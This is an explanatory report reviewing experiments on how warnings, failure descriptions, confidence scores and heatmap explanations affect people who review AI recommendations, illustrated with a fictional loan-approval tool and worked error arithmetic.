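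Experiment 3 also included people who worked without the AI. They misclassified 4% of the images in question, compared with 32% for people who had the AI and had read the warning. The AI helped with some other images, notably those with the reverse proportions of dark and light, where people were wrong 13% of the time without the AI and 3% to 5% of the time with it. Over all 60 images, though, people with the AI made about four errors each, whether or not they had read the warning, and people without the AI made about two.

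The errors people made after the AI was off matter because reviewers can pick up a model's mistakes as habits. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had already found this with the same kind of task. Students misclassified 2.2 of the ten critical images with the AI's help and 0.7 without it, and in a further experiment people kept making the AI's errors after it was gone. The 2026 warning may give some protection. In Experiment 3, unwarned people still did significantly worse than the no-AI group after the AI was off, and warned people did not, although the warned and unwarned groups again did not differ significantly from each other. A loan officer who has spent a year agreeing when the tool rejects applicants with irregular incomes may keep rejecting them when working alone, which matters if the bank counts on officers to take over when the tool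 is down.

### More checking without better hiring decisions

A hiring experiment shows in more detail what people do after they read a warning. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) gave 93 people, mostly psychology students, a dashboard that rated job applicants. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose the five best of ten applicants. The researchers had planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the applicant's academic title. The summary page did not reveal these errors, so participants had to open the applicants' professional profiles to find them.

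Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard, and two groups read something more:

- The error warning explained that an AI had processed the applications and that errors might occur with such systems. It told participants to check all relevant information before deciding.
- The responsibility text cited Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which limits decisions made solely by automated means. It told participants that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

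| | Basic text | Error warning | Responsibility text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profile pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed profile pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

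The error warning increased checking. For the first job, the warned group opened nearly twice as many detailed profile pages as the basic group, a significant difference. For the second job, the only significant differences were in the chatbot transcripts, where applicants had answered questions about their personality. The warned group spent 32 seconds on these, and the basic group spent 15. The warning had told people to check everything, and some of their extra effort went to these transcripts, which contained none of the planted errors.

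Participants who read the responsibility text reported feeling more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than the basic group. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that a reminder adds little because people in an experiment already expect someone to judge their work. The same might be true of a loan officer whose manager sees the default figures. In an older flight-simulator study they cite, making people responsible for their overall performance reduced automation bias, so making reviewers responsible may still help, but a paragraph of legal text seems a poor way to do it.

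Neither text significantly improved the choice of applicants. Every group picked more than four of the five suitable people on average, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could also easily have missed a small benefit. Participants who checked more tended to choose better, but that may be because they were more conscientious.

The warned group rated its own decisions significantly higher than the basic group did. Two of the four questions behind that rating asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked, so part of the difference may be the warned group accurately reporting that it checked more. Even so, a bank that warns its officers and then surveys them could easily get encouraging answers without any change in their decisions.

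In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same two texts changed the relationship between how evenly people looked through the applicants and how well they chose. The texts did not change it, but the error warning again increased the amount of information people looked at, so the null result doesn't contradict the earlier finding about checking. The paper is almost certainly a second analysis of the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, not a replication, because the two papers share authors and describe the same dashboard, the same planted errors and 93 participants with the same average age.

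They also found that participants made 31 of the 186 selections without opening any applicant's details, and all 31 contained errors. The applicant the AI had ranked first got the most attention. Participants who did open details tended to start from the AI's ranking when choosing whom to look at, which is unhelpful when one of the errors is an applicant ranked too low.

### Standing disclaimers

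Many chatbots display a permanent warning under the answer box. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three patients from written descriptions, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other possible diagnosis was correct. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The students rarely followed the AI even without the warning, so there was little reliance for it to reduce. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so the experiment measured willingness to take advice rather than the ability to recognise bad advice.

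Bo and colleagues (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a better result on one of two tasks. They recruited 400 people online and gave them advice from a language model that was bad as often as it was good. Some saw a fixed reminder below each answer to verify the information, because the model might not know their full context. On logic questions from a law-school entrance test, the reminder improved the ratio of good advice adopted to bad advice adopted. On quantity estimates, it generally made people move less towards the model's figure but did not help them tell good advice from bad. It did not significantly raise final accuracy on either task. The researchers doubt that such a message would keep working for long, since people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded.

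Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this literature and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they considered. They separate three things that experiments often treat as one: whether people suspect an answer, whether they verify it and whether they rely on it. This distinction fits the hiring experiment, where the warning led people to suspect and verify answers, but only a successful check can change a decision. In one of the studies they review, a message about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false statements.

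### Overruling a model that was right

Caution can also make results worse. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true. Each account came with the verdict and confidence of a supposed lie-detection AI, shown on a single scale from certain lie to certain truth. Half the participants saw verdicts that were 89% accurate and half saw verdicts that were 54% accurate, and each group was told its figure.

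The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and 1 is perfect. The accurate AI scored 0.90 on its own. People who saw its verdicts and confidence and knew its accuracy scored 0.76, so they would have done considerably better by copying it every time. With the inaccurate AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI scored 0.54, which is not a significant difference.

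Participants' answers were furthest from the AI's when it confidently called an account a lie. The scale probably explains part of this, because a person who gives moderate answers will always be further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But the gap did not grow with the AI's confidence when it called an account true, so something about accusations seems to matter. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and dislike accusing someone wrongly. They also found that the gap was larger for participants who thought they were better than the AI at detecting lies, although people generally perform close to chance at this task.

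Everyone in the experiment received an accuracy figure, so the experiment cannot show whether giving one is better or worse than giving none. The 89% figure brought people closer to the AI than the 54% figure did, as it should, but only by about five points on a 100-point scale, even though 54% is barely better than chance. A loan officer would make a similar mistake by softening the tool's firmest refusals because a refusal feels harsh, without having any information about the applicants that the tool lacks.

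A warning can also be wrong for a particular model. Vicente and Matute cite Gaba and colleagues (2024), who found that people trusted a fair model less when it came with an explicit warning about bias.

### Why a rate raises caution everywhere

An overall error rate gives the loan officer a reason to check every file more carefully, but it doesn't show which ones need it most. The results of this extra checking depend on how well the officer judges each file.

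Suppose the officer properly studies a share *v* of the files and accepts the recommendation in the rest. Within the studied files, let *p* be the share of wrong recommendations that the officer corrects and *w* the share of correct ones that the officer wrongly changes. The catch rate is then *c* = *vp* and the false override rate is *f* = *vw*, so

*c*/*f* = *p*/*w*

The amount of checking, *v*, cancels out, so a warning that only makes the officer study more files can't lift *c*/*f* above (1 − *e*)/*e*, the level at which review starts to reduce errors. The extra checking multiplies whatever good or harm the officer was already doing.

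Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and an officer corrects 40% of the errors in the files they study (*p*) but wrongly changes 1% of the correct recommendations in those files (*w*). On balance, this officer prevents about 5 errors by studying half the files and 10 or 11 by studying all of them. An officer who corrects the same share of errors but wrongly changes 4% of the correct recommendations adds 9 errors by studying half the files and 18 by studying all of them, so a warning that doubled this officer's checking would double the damage. A warning may also make an officer more willing to override the model, which raises both *p* and *w*, and knowing the overall error rate doesn't ensure that *p* rises more.

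This largely explains why the experiments disagree. In the tissue task, the AI's errors were easy to see. People without the AI correctly classified 96% of the images that it got wrong and about 97% of the rest, so *p*/*w* was about 32, while the AI's error rate required only 5. Looking more carefully was therefore almost certain to help. In lie detection, people's own judgement is close to guessing, which puts *p*/*w* near 1, and with an 89% accurate model the ratio has to exceed 8, so each additional departure from the model was likely to do harm. Before writing any warning, a developer can test its own reviewers by having a few loan officers judge old files without the tool. If their judgement is much weaker than the tool's and they have no outside information, a sentence that encourages general suspicion is a bad idea.

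The error rate has one legitimate use in deciding a single case, which is to determine how strong a reason the officer needs to override the model. By the earlier condition for an override, a warning sign has to be more than 4 times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones if the model is wrong 20% of the time, but more than 19 times as common if it is wrong 5% of the time. A 5% error rate is therefore mostly a reason to leave the recommendation alone. Few officers will work this out for themselves, so the developer should state it in the instructions.

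### From the laboratory to the loan office

The participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers, not people doing their own jobs. Most sessions lasted ten to twenty minutes, and people usually read the warning shortly before the first case. A loan officer may have read the warning months ago, reviewed thousands of recommendations since, and just seen a long run of correct ones. For this reason, Kupfer and colleagues recommend repeating the warning regularly. They also note that experiencing a system's failures seems to affect people more than reading about them.

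Experienced recruiters who trust their own judgement may rely less on a tool than students do, which would make a warning less necessary. But the lie-detection results suggest that the same confidence could also lead them to overrule the tool when it is right. Workload probably matters too. Students with ten minutes for ten applicants had time to open twice as many pages. An officer with a daily quota might respond to the same warning by checking a few more files at random, or might do nothing.

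The error rates in the experiments were also unusually high. Vicente and Matute told people that 20% of recommendations were wrong, and nobody in these studies was told 5% or 1%. A figure that low could well reassure people. That may be the correct response to a good model, but a developer that relies on the sentence to make officers vigilant should not assume that the 20% result carries over to lower rates.

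In lending, an error rate based on repayment records covers only approvals, and the error rate for refusals is unknown. The developer of the loan tool should tell officers this, perhaps by writing: "In our tests, about 5% of approvals went to applicants who later defaulted. We do not know how many refusals are wrong. Change a recommendation only when the file, or something you know about the applicant, gives you a specific reason, not just a vague doubt."

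## Telling reviewers where the model fails

An overall error rate gives a loan officer no way to choose which files to study. A failure description does, if the officer can recognise the files it fits. Suppose it fits a share *s* of the wrong recommendations and a share *t* of the right ones, and the officer studies only those files. With *p* and *w* again as the shares of wrong and right recommendations that the officer changes in the studied files, the catch rate is *sp*, the false override rate is *tw*, and

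*c*/*f* = (*s*/*t*) × (*p*/*w*)

The amount of checking no longer cancels out, because the officer now studies a larger share of the wrong recommendations than of the right ones. The officer in the last example corrects 40% of errors but wrongly changes 4% of correct recommendations, so studying all 1,000 files fixes 20 errors and adds 38. If a description of where the model fails fits 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 60 of the 950 right ones, the same officer can study only those 90 files. Review then fixes 12 errors and adds 2 or 3, so it does more good than harm even though the officer's judgement hasn't improved.

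This theory depends on officers spotting the right files, knowing what to do with them and leaving the rest alone, and experiments on all three have had mixed results.

### Professionals who knew the AI was biased

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the most discouraging result. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran the experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring or lending decisions.

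The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. As job applicants, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. As borrowers, they received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict from personal data who would be among the top 30%. A "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

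Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. No AI was given to 460 people, while 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Those with the generic AI read that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also saw how highly it valued each characteristic and how it graded every applicant on each one. Those with the fair AI read that relying on it ensured they would not discriminate on protected characteristics.

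Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, and its biases influenced their choices. Without an AI, they tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. People with the generic AI also discriminated against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce the nationality bias. The preferences participants had stated beforehand influenced their choices equally strongly whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

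These results don't rule out an effect of the warning, because no group used the generic AI without it, and such a group might have discriminated more. Still, if the text mattered much, one would expect the two groups to differ in how far they followed the AI, since one had read a caution and the other a reassurance. Participants also relied little on the AI, which left little reliance for a warning to reduce. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

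The payment scheme also discouraged participants from acting on the warning. Most would have earned significantly more by always following their AI, whichever one they had, than they did by making their own choices. The warning was about discrimination and gave no reason to think that the generic AI predicted performance badly, so anyone who acted on it had to be willing to earn less.

Participants also had no instruction on what to do. Group bias largely shows only across many cases, so no single pair could prove that the AI had chosen wrongly. But participants could have checked whether a recommendation still held without the gender and nationality grades shown on the screen. In the example that Gaudeul and colleagues print, the AI prefers a German man to an Italian woman. Without those grades, the two differ only in age, slightly in the man's favour, so the recommendation might well stand,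 though in another pair it might not. The text could have included an instruction to make this check whenever the applicants differed in gender or nationality, although it would miss any bias that enters through other characteristics, such as income.

Afterwards, the researchers interviewed 13 participants and held small workshops with them. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They thought they could judge an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities better than the AI, but wanted more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override it. They also lacked feedback on whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. The Joint Research Centre's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding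 the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), also calls for clearer guidelines on when to override.

Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but their answers are plausible. If a loan officer reads in a supplier's document that the tool disadvantages some group, but a manager says the bank wants the tool's recommendations followed, the officer will probably listen to the manager. The developer should therefore ask the bank to put the override rule into its own lending policy.

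### Tasks in which descriptions helped

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) come closest to directly comparing a general accuracy figure with a failure description, in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite photographs and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, a second had an AI that they were told was 90% accurate, and a third had the same AI and accuracy figure, plus descriptions of where the AI failed.

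The AI was simulated. Each person judged 30 items, and the AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones but only two of the five items of one type and one of the five of another. When an item of either type came up, the third group saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", so they didn't have to remember the description or work out whether it applied.

| Task | AI right on 2 of 5 | AI right on 1 of 5 | Did descriptions significantly improve accuracy on these types, compared with the AI alone? |
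|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks | No |
| Satellite photographs | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses | No |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren | Two kinds of woodpecker | Only for woodpeckers |

The failure description worked as intended for the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart fairly well on their own, did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answer, and recovered when they also saw the description.

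Overall, people with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people without an AI on the hotel reviews (by somewhere between 6 and 22 percentage points) and on the birds (by up to 16). They were not significantly more accurate in any task than people who had the AI and only the 90% figure. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Descriptions of the AI's mistakes did not help with the satellite photographs, because people labelled about 90% of them correctly on their own and noticed the mistakes anyway. With the hotel reviews, people were right only 56% of the time unaided, barely better than guessing, so learning that the AI was probably wrong left them unsure what to answer. But a review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right one time in five, the opposite answer is right four times in five. An instruction to choose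 the opposite answer would have let people label most of these reviews correctly without any skill at spotting fakes. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that these descriptions were not actionable enough. They recommend that a description be actionable, simple, and significant, by which they mean that it covers only common or serious failures.

People with descriptions also relied somewhat more on the AI for ordinary items than people with the AI alone, though the difference was not significant. If the effect is real, it may matter as much as the extra errors caught. An officer who knows where the loan tool tends to fail has less reason to second-guess it elsewhere, and so may make fewer groundless overrides.

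### Rules that people learned in advance

A more ambitious approach improved results on one task but not on another. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked people whether blurred photographs taken from a car contained a traffic light. An image-recognition model gave them its answer, its confidence and a box around any light it found.

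To find the rules, the researchers first recorded how 25 people performed with and without the model. An algorithm grouped similar photographs and searched for groups in which people would do better if they used the model's answer more or ignored it. A language model then described each group and revised the description against counterexamples. For example, one group contained empty highways at night, but the first description left out that they were empty. The algorithm found a photograph of a busy city street at night that fitted the description well but did not belong to the group, so the language model rewrote the description to mention an uncongested highway.

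New participants learned ten such rules through short lessons. In each lesson they judged a photograph, found out whether they and the model were right, and then read the rule and saw more examples. Other groups saw the relevant rule beside each photograph, either instead of the lessons or in addition to them. The researchers repeated the experiment with seven rules, using multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

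| | Traffic lights, correct | Exam questions, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with model | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With rules beside the cases | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

In the traffic-light task, the lessons significantly raised accuracy, by 5.4 percentage points over working with the model alone. They also cut the time per photograph from 7.8 to 5.9 seconds. No other way of giving people rules significantly changed accuracy in either task. Practice may explain part of the gain, because a version of the lessons with examples and feedback but no written rules reached 80.4% accuracy, though it also used a different algorithm to choose the photographs.

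Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of benefit on the exam questions. The model was far better than the people, so they had little to contribute. The model also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and some of these explanations expressed uncertainty, so people may already have had a usable warning.

The written rule probably matters because people are not very good at finding one themselves. In an earlier study by the same group, only half the participants accurately described the model's weak areas after seeing examples. Those who did made significantly better decisions.

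### Whether the reviewer can recognise the case

Everyone in the traffic-light experiment, including those who had no lessons, first read a card about the model. It listed the average accuracy of the model and of people, the source of the training data, and the model's accuracy on several kinds of photograph. The card contained more than many instructions for use do. Yet people who read it and then worked with the model did no better than people working alone.

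The card's contents suggest why. The model was right on 62% of photographs with one to four traffic lights, 86% of those with none and 90% of those with more than five. A person would have to find the traffic lights first to know which figure applied. For categories that anyone could see, such as photographs with no cars or few pedestrians, the model's accuracy was between 75% and 83%, too close to the 78% average to be much use.

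A developer could easily make the same mistake with the figures for each group that Article 13 may require it to disclose. "The tool is less accurate for applicants who later lose their jobs" might be true and well measured, but officers can't apply it because they don't know who will lose their job. A failure description has to use a condition the officer can see before knowing the right answer.

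Even a visible condition can mislead people if its boundaries are unclear. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) returned to the exam questions and reused the earlier experiment's descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses. They measured whether people could tell when to use the model, rather than how many questions people got right. They reasoned that someone may know that a model is likely to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question.

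Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, judged 20 questions before and after reading the descriptions. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large. But the study had no control group and used the same questions both times, so part of the gain may come from familiarity.

The results also varied between subject areas. For questions about global facts, the share of correct judgements rose from 13% to 87%, and for elementary mathematics from 60% to 92%. For moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%, and for machine learning from 50% to 8%. Some participants were right only a quarter of the time even after the teaching. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. A loan officer given the description "irregular income" might make the same mistake and start overriding the tool for anyone who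 is self-employed.

### Which failures are worth describing

Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding whether to teach a failure pattern. *Coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern, which is *s* in the formula above. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong outputs that fit the pattern divided by the number of right ones:

error ratio = *es* / ((1 − *e*)*t*)

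An error ratio above 1 means that the model is wrong in more than half of the cases that fit the description, which is the condition given earlier for overriding it when all mistakes are equally bad. Stringham and colleagues used a lower cutoff of 0.5, or one wrong output in three. That seems reasonable if reviewers are meant to check something in those cases, but too low if they are meant to overrule the model without checking.

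An officer who acts only on a failure description can't catch errors outside it, however carefully they read the file. The share of errors a description covers may also shrink as models improve. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required. For GPT-3.5, five skills reached the cutoff, and together they covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one did, covering 11.2% of its errors. Both models are old now, and two are too few to establish a trend, but a developer shouldn't assume that the remaining errors of a very accurate model will fall into groups that anyone can describe. If they don't, the developer may have no failure description worth writing, and should tell the bank so rather than fill the space with vague cautions.

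Language models can help search for patterns, but they need checking. When Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of a model's errors and asked what the errors had in common, its descriptions usually came close to the known patterns. The method behind the traffic-light rules did worse on these problems, often leaving out important details. That may partly explain why the rules for the exam questions didn't help.

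### Labels for clinical models

Medicine has tried to standardise this kind of information. In 2020, Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, covering a model's purpose, validation, directions for use and warnings. The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the certification rules for electronic health records, later adopted a similar idea. It required certified software to make 31 "source attributes" available for any predictive tool the software supplied, such as a sepsis alert. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, the aim was to give clinical users consistent basic information for assessing the algorithms they use in making decisions.

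The attributes include the tool's intended use and population, its known risks and limits, its training data and its performance. The requirement has applied since January 2025, but ONC removed it in a final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

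According to Nonalgorithmic, one of ONC's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" while caring for patients. The others were the cost of compliance and the view that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and for a federal rule against discrimination. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change.

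It isn't surprising that clinicians rarely opened the cards. A doctor with a sepsis alert would have to leave the patient's record, find the card and pick out the one attribute that bears on this patient, if there is one. But the cards covered everything from funding to maintenance plans, so the low readership is weak evidence of whether a short failure description would help that doctor. It also doesn't show whether the clinicians who did open the cards understood them.

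Most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy, approve and monitor software. Nonalgorithmic agrees, and advises hospitals to demand the 31 attributes in their contracts from now on. Many of these tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of devices, so a contract may be the only way to get the information. Developers should still write the full label for those teams. Clinicians need a separate text of a few lines, containing only the failures they can recognise and act on.

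### One limitation, rewritten

Suppose the instructions for the fictional loan tool contain this sentence: "Performance may be reduced for applicants with non-standard income." A loan officer can't tell from this which incomes count as non-standard, whether the tool is too harsh or too lenient with those applicants, or what to do about it. A usable version has a condition the officer can recognise, a reason and an action. Each part depends on something the developer has to measure.

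| Part | Text for the loan officer | What the developer must have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "The tool recommends refusal, and the highest of the three payslips is at least 25% above the lowest." | How often this is true of wrong refusals and of right ones |
| Reason | "The tool estimates yearly income from three payslips, so it can mistake a few slow months for a low income." | Whether the recommendation changes when the tool receives the correct income |
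| Action | "Work out the average monthly income from 12 months of bank statements. Approve the loan if this meets the bank's minimum and the credit report shows no missed payments. Otherwise, keep the refusal." | How many wrong and right refusals officers change when they follow these steps |

The reason is worth including because it helps the officer with cases that the condition doesn't quite fit. An officer who knows that slow months cause the problem can see that it doesn't affect a self-employed applicant with steady earnings.

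Wrong refusals are hard to measure because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The developer can instead test for refusals caused by a wrong income estimate. It could collect 1,000 refusals from pilot banks, obtain a year of bank statements for each applicant, and rerun the tool with the correct average income. If the recommendation changes to approval in 50 cases, the developer can count those refusals as wrong, in the sense that the tool would not have made them with the correct income. This doesn't prove that the 50 applicants would have repaid, and it misses wrong refusals with other causes.

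Now suppose the condition is true of 30 of the 50 wrong refusals and 60 of the 950 right ones. Its coverage is 60% and its error ratio is 0.5, so the tool is still right in two thirds of the marked cases. An officer who approved all 90 applicants would fix 30 errors and add 60. The bank statements make the description useful. If officers in a trial follow the steps and approve 27 of the 30 wrongly refused applicants and 3 of the other 60, they fix 27 errors and add 3, which leaves 26 wrong decisions instead of 50. Even at 15 minutes each, the 90 files take less than 23 hours, compared with 100 hours for reading all 1,000 at six minutes each.

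The bank's costs leave less room for mistakes. If a good customer is worth 1 unit, a bad loan costs 5, and every added error is a bad loan, the officers gain the bank 27 units and lose it 15. If they had wrongly approved 6 of the 60 applicants instead of 3, the bank would have lost 3 units overall, and the trial is too small to rule that out. The developer would need a larger trial before recommending that officers approve these loans. It should also choose the 25% threshold on one set of files and count the errors on another, because a threshold will nearly always look better on the files used to choose it.

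The tool already reads the payslips, so the developer could have it detect this condition and either withhold the recommendation or ask for the bank statements, which would be more reliable than written guidance. If the developer keeps the recommendation, it can at least show the loan officer the guidance beside the refusals it concerns, as Cabrera and colleagues did with their descriptions, and reserve written instructions for conditions that only a person can see.

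## What to show the reviewer about each case

General instructions are the same for every case, but a developer can also supply information with each output, and different kinds of information reveal different errors. The loan tool could show the payslip it took the applicant's income from, a score for how likely its recommendation is to be right, an explanation of which facts counted most, or a record of the steps it followed.

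| Shown with the output | What it could reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source evidence: the documents behind the output | The tool took a monthly salary for a yearly one | The tool never read the employer's letter |
| Confidence score: the estimated chance that the output is right | Errors are more common in this group of files | The tool is confident and wrong |
| Explanation: the facts or image areas that influenced the output most | The applicant's postcode counted heavily | The tool used sensible facts but weighed them badly |
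| Record of steps | The tool found no credit report and used an estimate | The record describes a step that didn't happen |

### Source evidence

An officer who sees "yearly income: €2,400" next to a March payslip for €2,400 can spot the mistake in seconds, without assessing the whole application. Suppose 10 of the loan tool's 50 errors are misread incomes. At 15 seconds per comparison, checking all 1,000 files takes about four hours. If officers correct nine of the ten errors and wrongly change one sound recommendation, they prevent a net eight errors in that time, whereas the officer in the first example prevented one in 100 hours.

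Source evidence is limited because the software selects it. Showing the officer the payslips won't reveal a letter that the tool never read, and a neat set of excerpts may make the rest of the file seem unnecessary. A developer should link each excerpt to the full file and list the documents that the tool did not use.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the tool's actual accuracy, so that recommendations scored 90% are right 90% of the time. Suppose the loan tool gives 100 of its 1,000 recommendations a score of 70% and the other 900 an average score of about 98%. If the scores are calibrated, 30 of the 100 and 20 of the 900 are wrong. The earlier officer corrects 40% of errors but wrongly changes 4% of correct recommendations. If that officer studies only the 100 low-scoring files, review fixes 12 errors and adds about 3, much as it did with the failure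 description.

The score helps the officer choose files, but it doesn't justify an override. Even in the low-scoring group, the tool is right seven times in ten. When all errors are equally bad, a calibrated score alone can never justify overturning a yes-or-no recommendation. If a refusal scored below 50%, approval would have been the better recommendation, and a sensibly built tool would have made it.

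Confidence scores also miss errors that come from facts outside the model. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied a tool that recommends admitting or discharging cancer patients with COVID-19. They wrote ten patient cases, including two patients the tool would wrongly discharge. Both needed admission because of their recent chemotherapy, but the tool assesses only the severity of COVID-19. The tool gave no confidence score, but if it had, the score might well have been high for these two patients, because the tool could have assessed their infections correctly.

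Of the 23 health professionals in that study, 22 wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was and 20 which factors contributed to it. That is a good reason to offer a score, but it doesn't show they would use it well. In the lie-detection experiment, people saw the accurate AI's confidence and still did considerably worse than the AI alone.

Developers also need to check calibration on each customer's cases, since a score that is accurate for one bank's applicants may be too high for another's. They can't check it against repayment for refused applicants, who never get the loan. "In our tests, 3 in 10 approvals with this score went to applicants who later defaulted" is more useful to an officer than "70%", because it names the predicted outcome and limits the claim to approvals.

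### Heatmaps that exposed a bias

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA, is the best-known test of AI explanations in medicine. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital clinicians, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part online. They read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. Participants judged whether each patient had each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition).

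The first two cases came without AI, the next six with AI predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps, which coloured the areas of the X-ray that influenced the model most.

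The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases. The model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The researchers expected clinicians to find this obviously wrong. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the following results.

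| | Correct without heatmaps | Correct with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (all clinicians) | 73% | 73% |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points, mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases that patients did not have. The heatmaps reduced that loss by about 2 points, which was not a significant difference. Their benefit with the accurate model was also small enough to be due to chance.

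For a heatmap to help, clinicians had to notice that the colour was on the bones, understand that the coloured areas had driven the prediction, conclude that the prediction was worthless, and set it aside. About two thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics, so many had no reason to look for this. Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers also suspected that clinicians lacked training with such explanations, and thought that images might be a poor way to describe what a model is doing.

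A heatmap also couldn't help with the diagnosis itself. If it highlights the ribs, the clinician has a reason to ignore the prediction but no evidence about whether the patient has pneumonia. Even a clinician who understood the heatmap perfectly would then have to diagnose the patient unaided, with about 73% accuracy.

The experiment did not test a written description of the model's failures, so one might still help. Clinicians could check a case against "This model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over" by reading its first line, without interpreting an image. The experiment was also an online survey whose participants had little time to get used to the tool, and radiologists might have read the heatmaps better.

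Specialists reading scans had a similar result with an accurate model. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw highlighted images, but this further increase was not significant.

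### Explained advice in hiring

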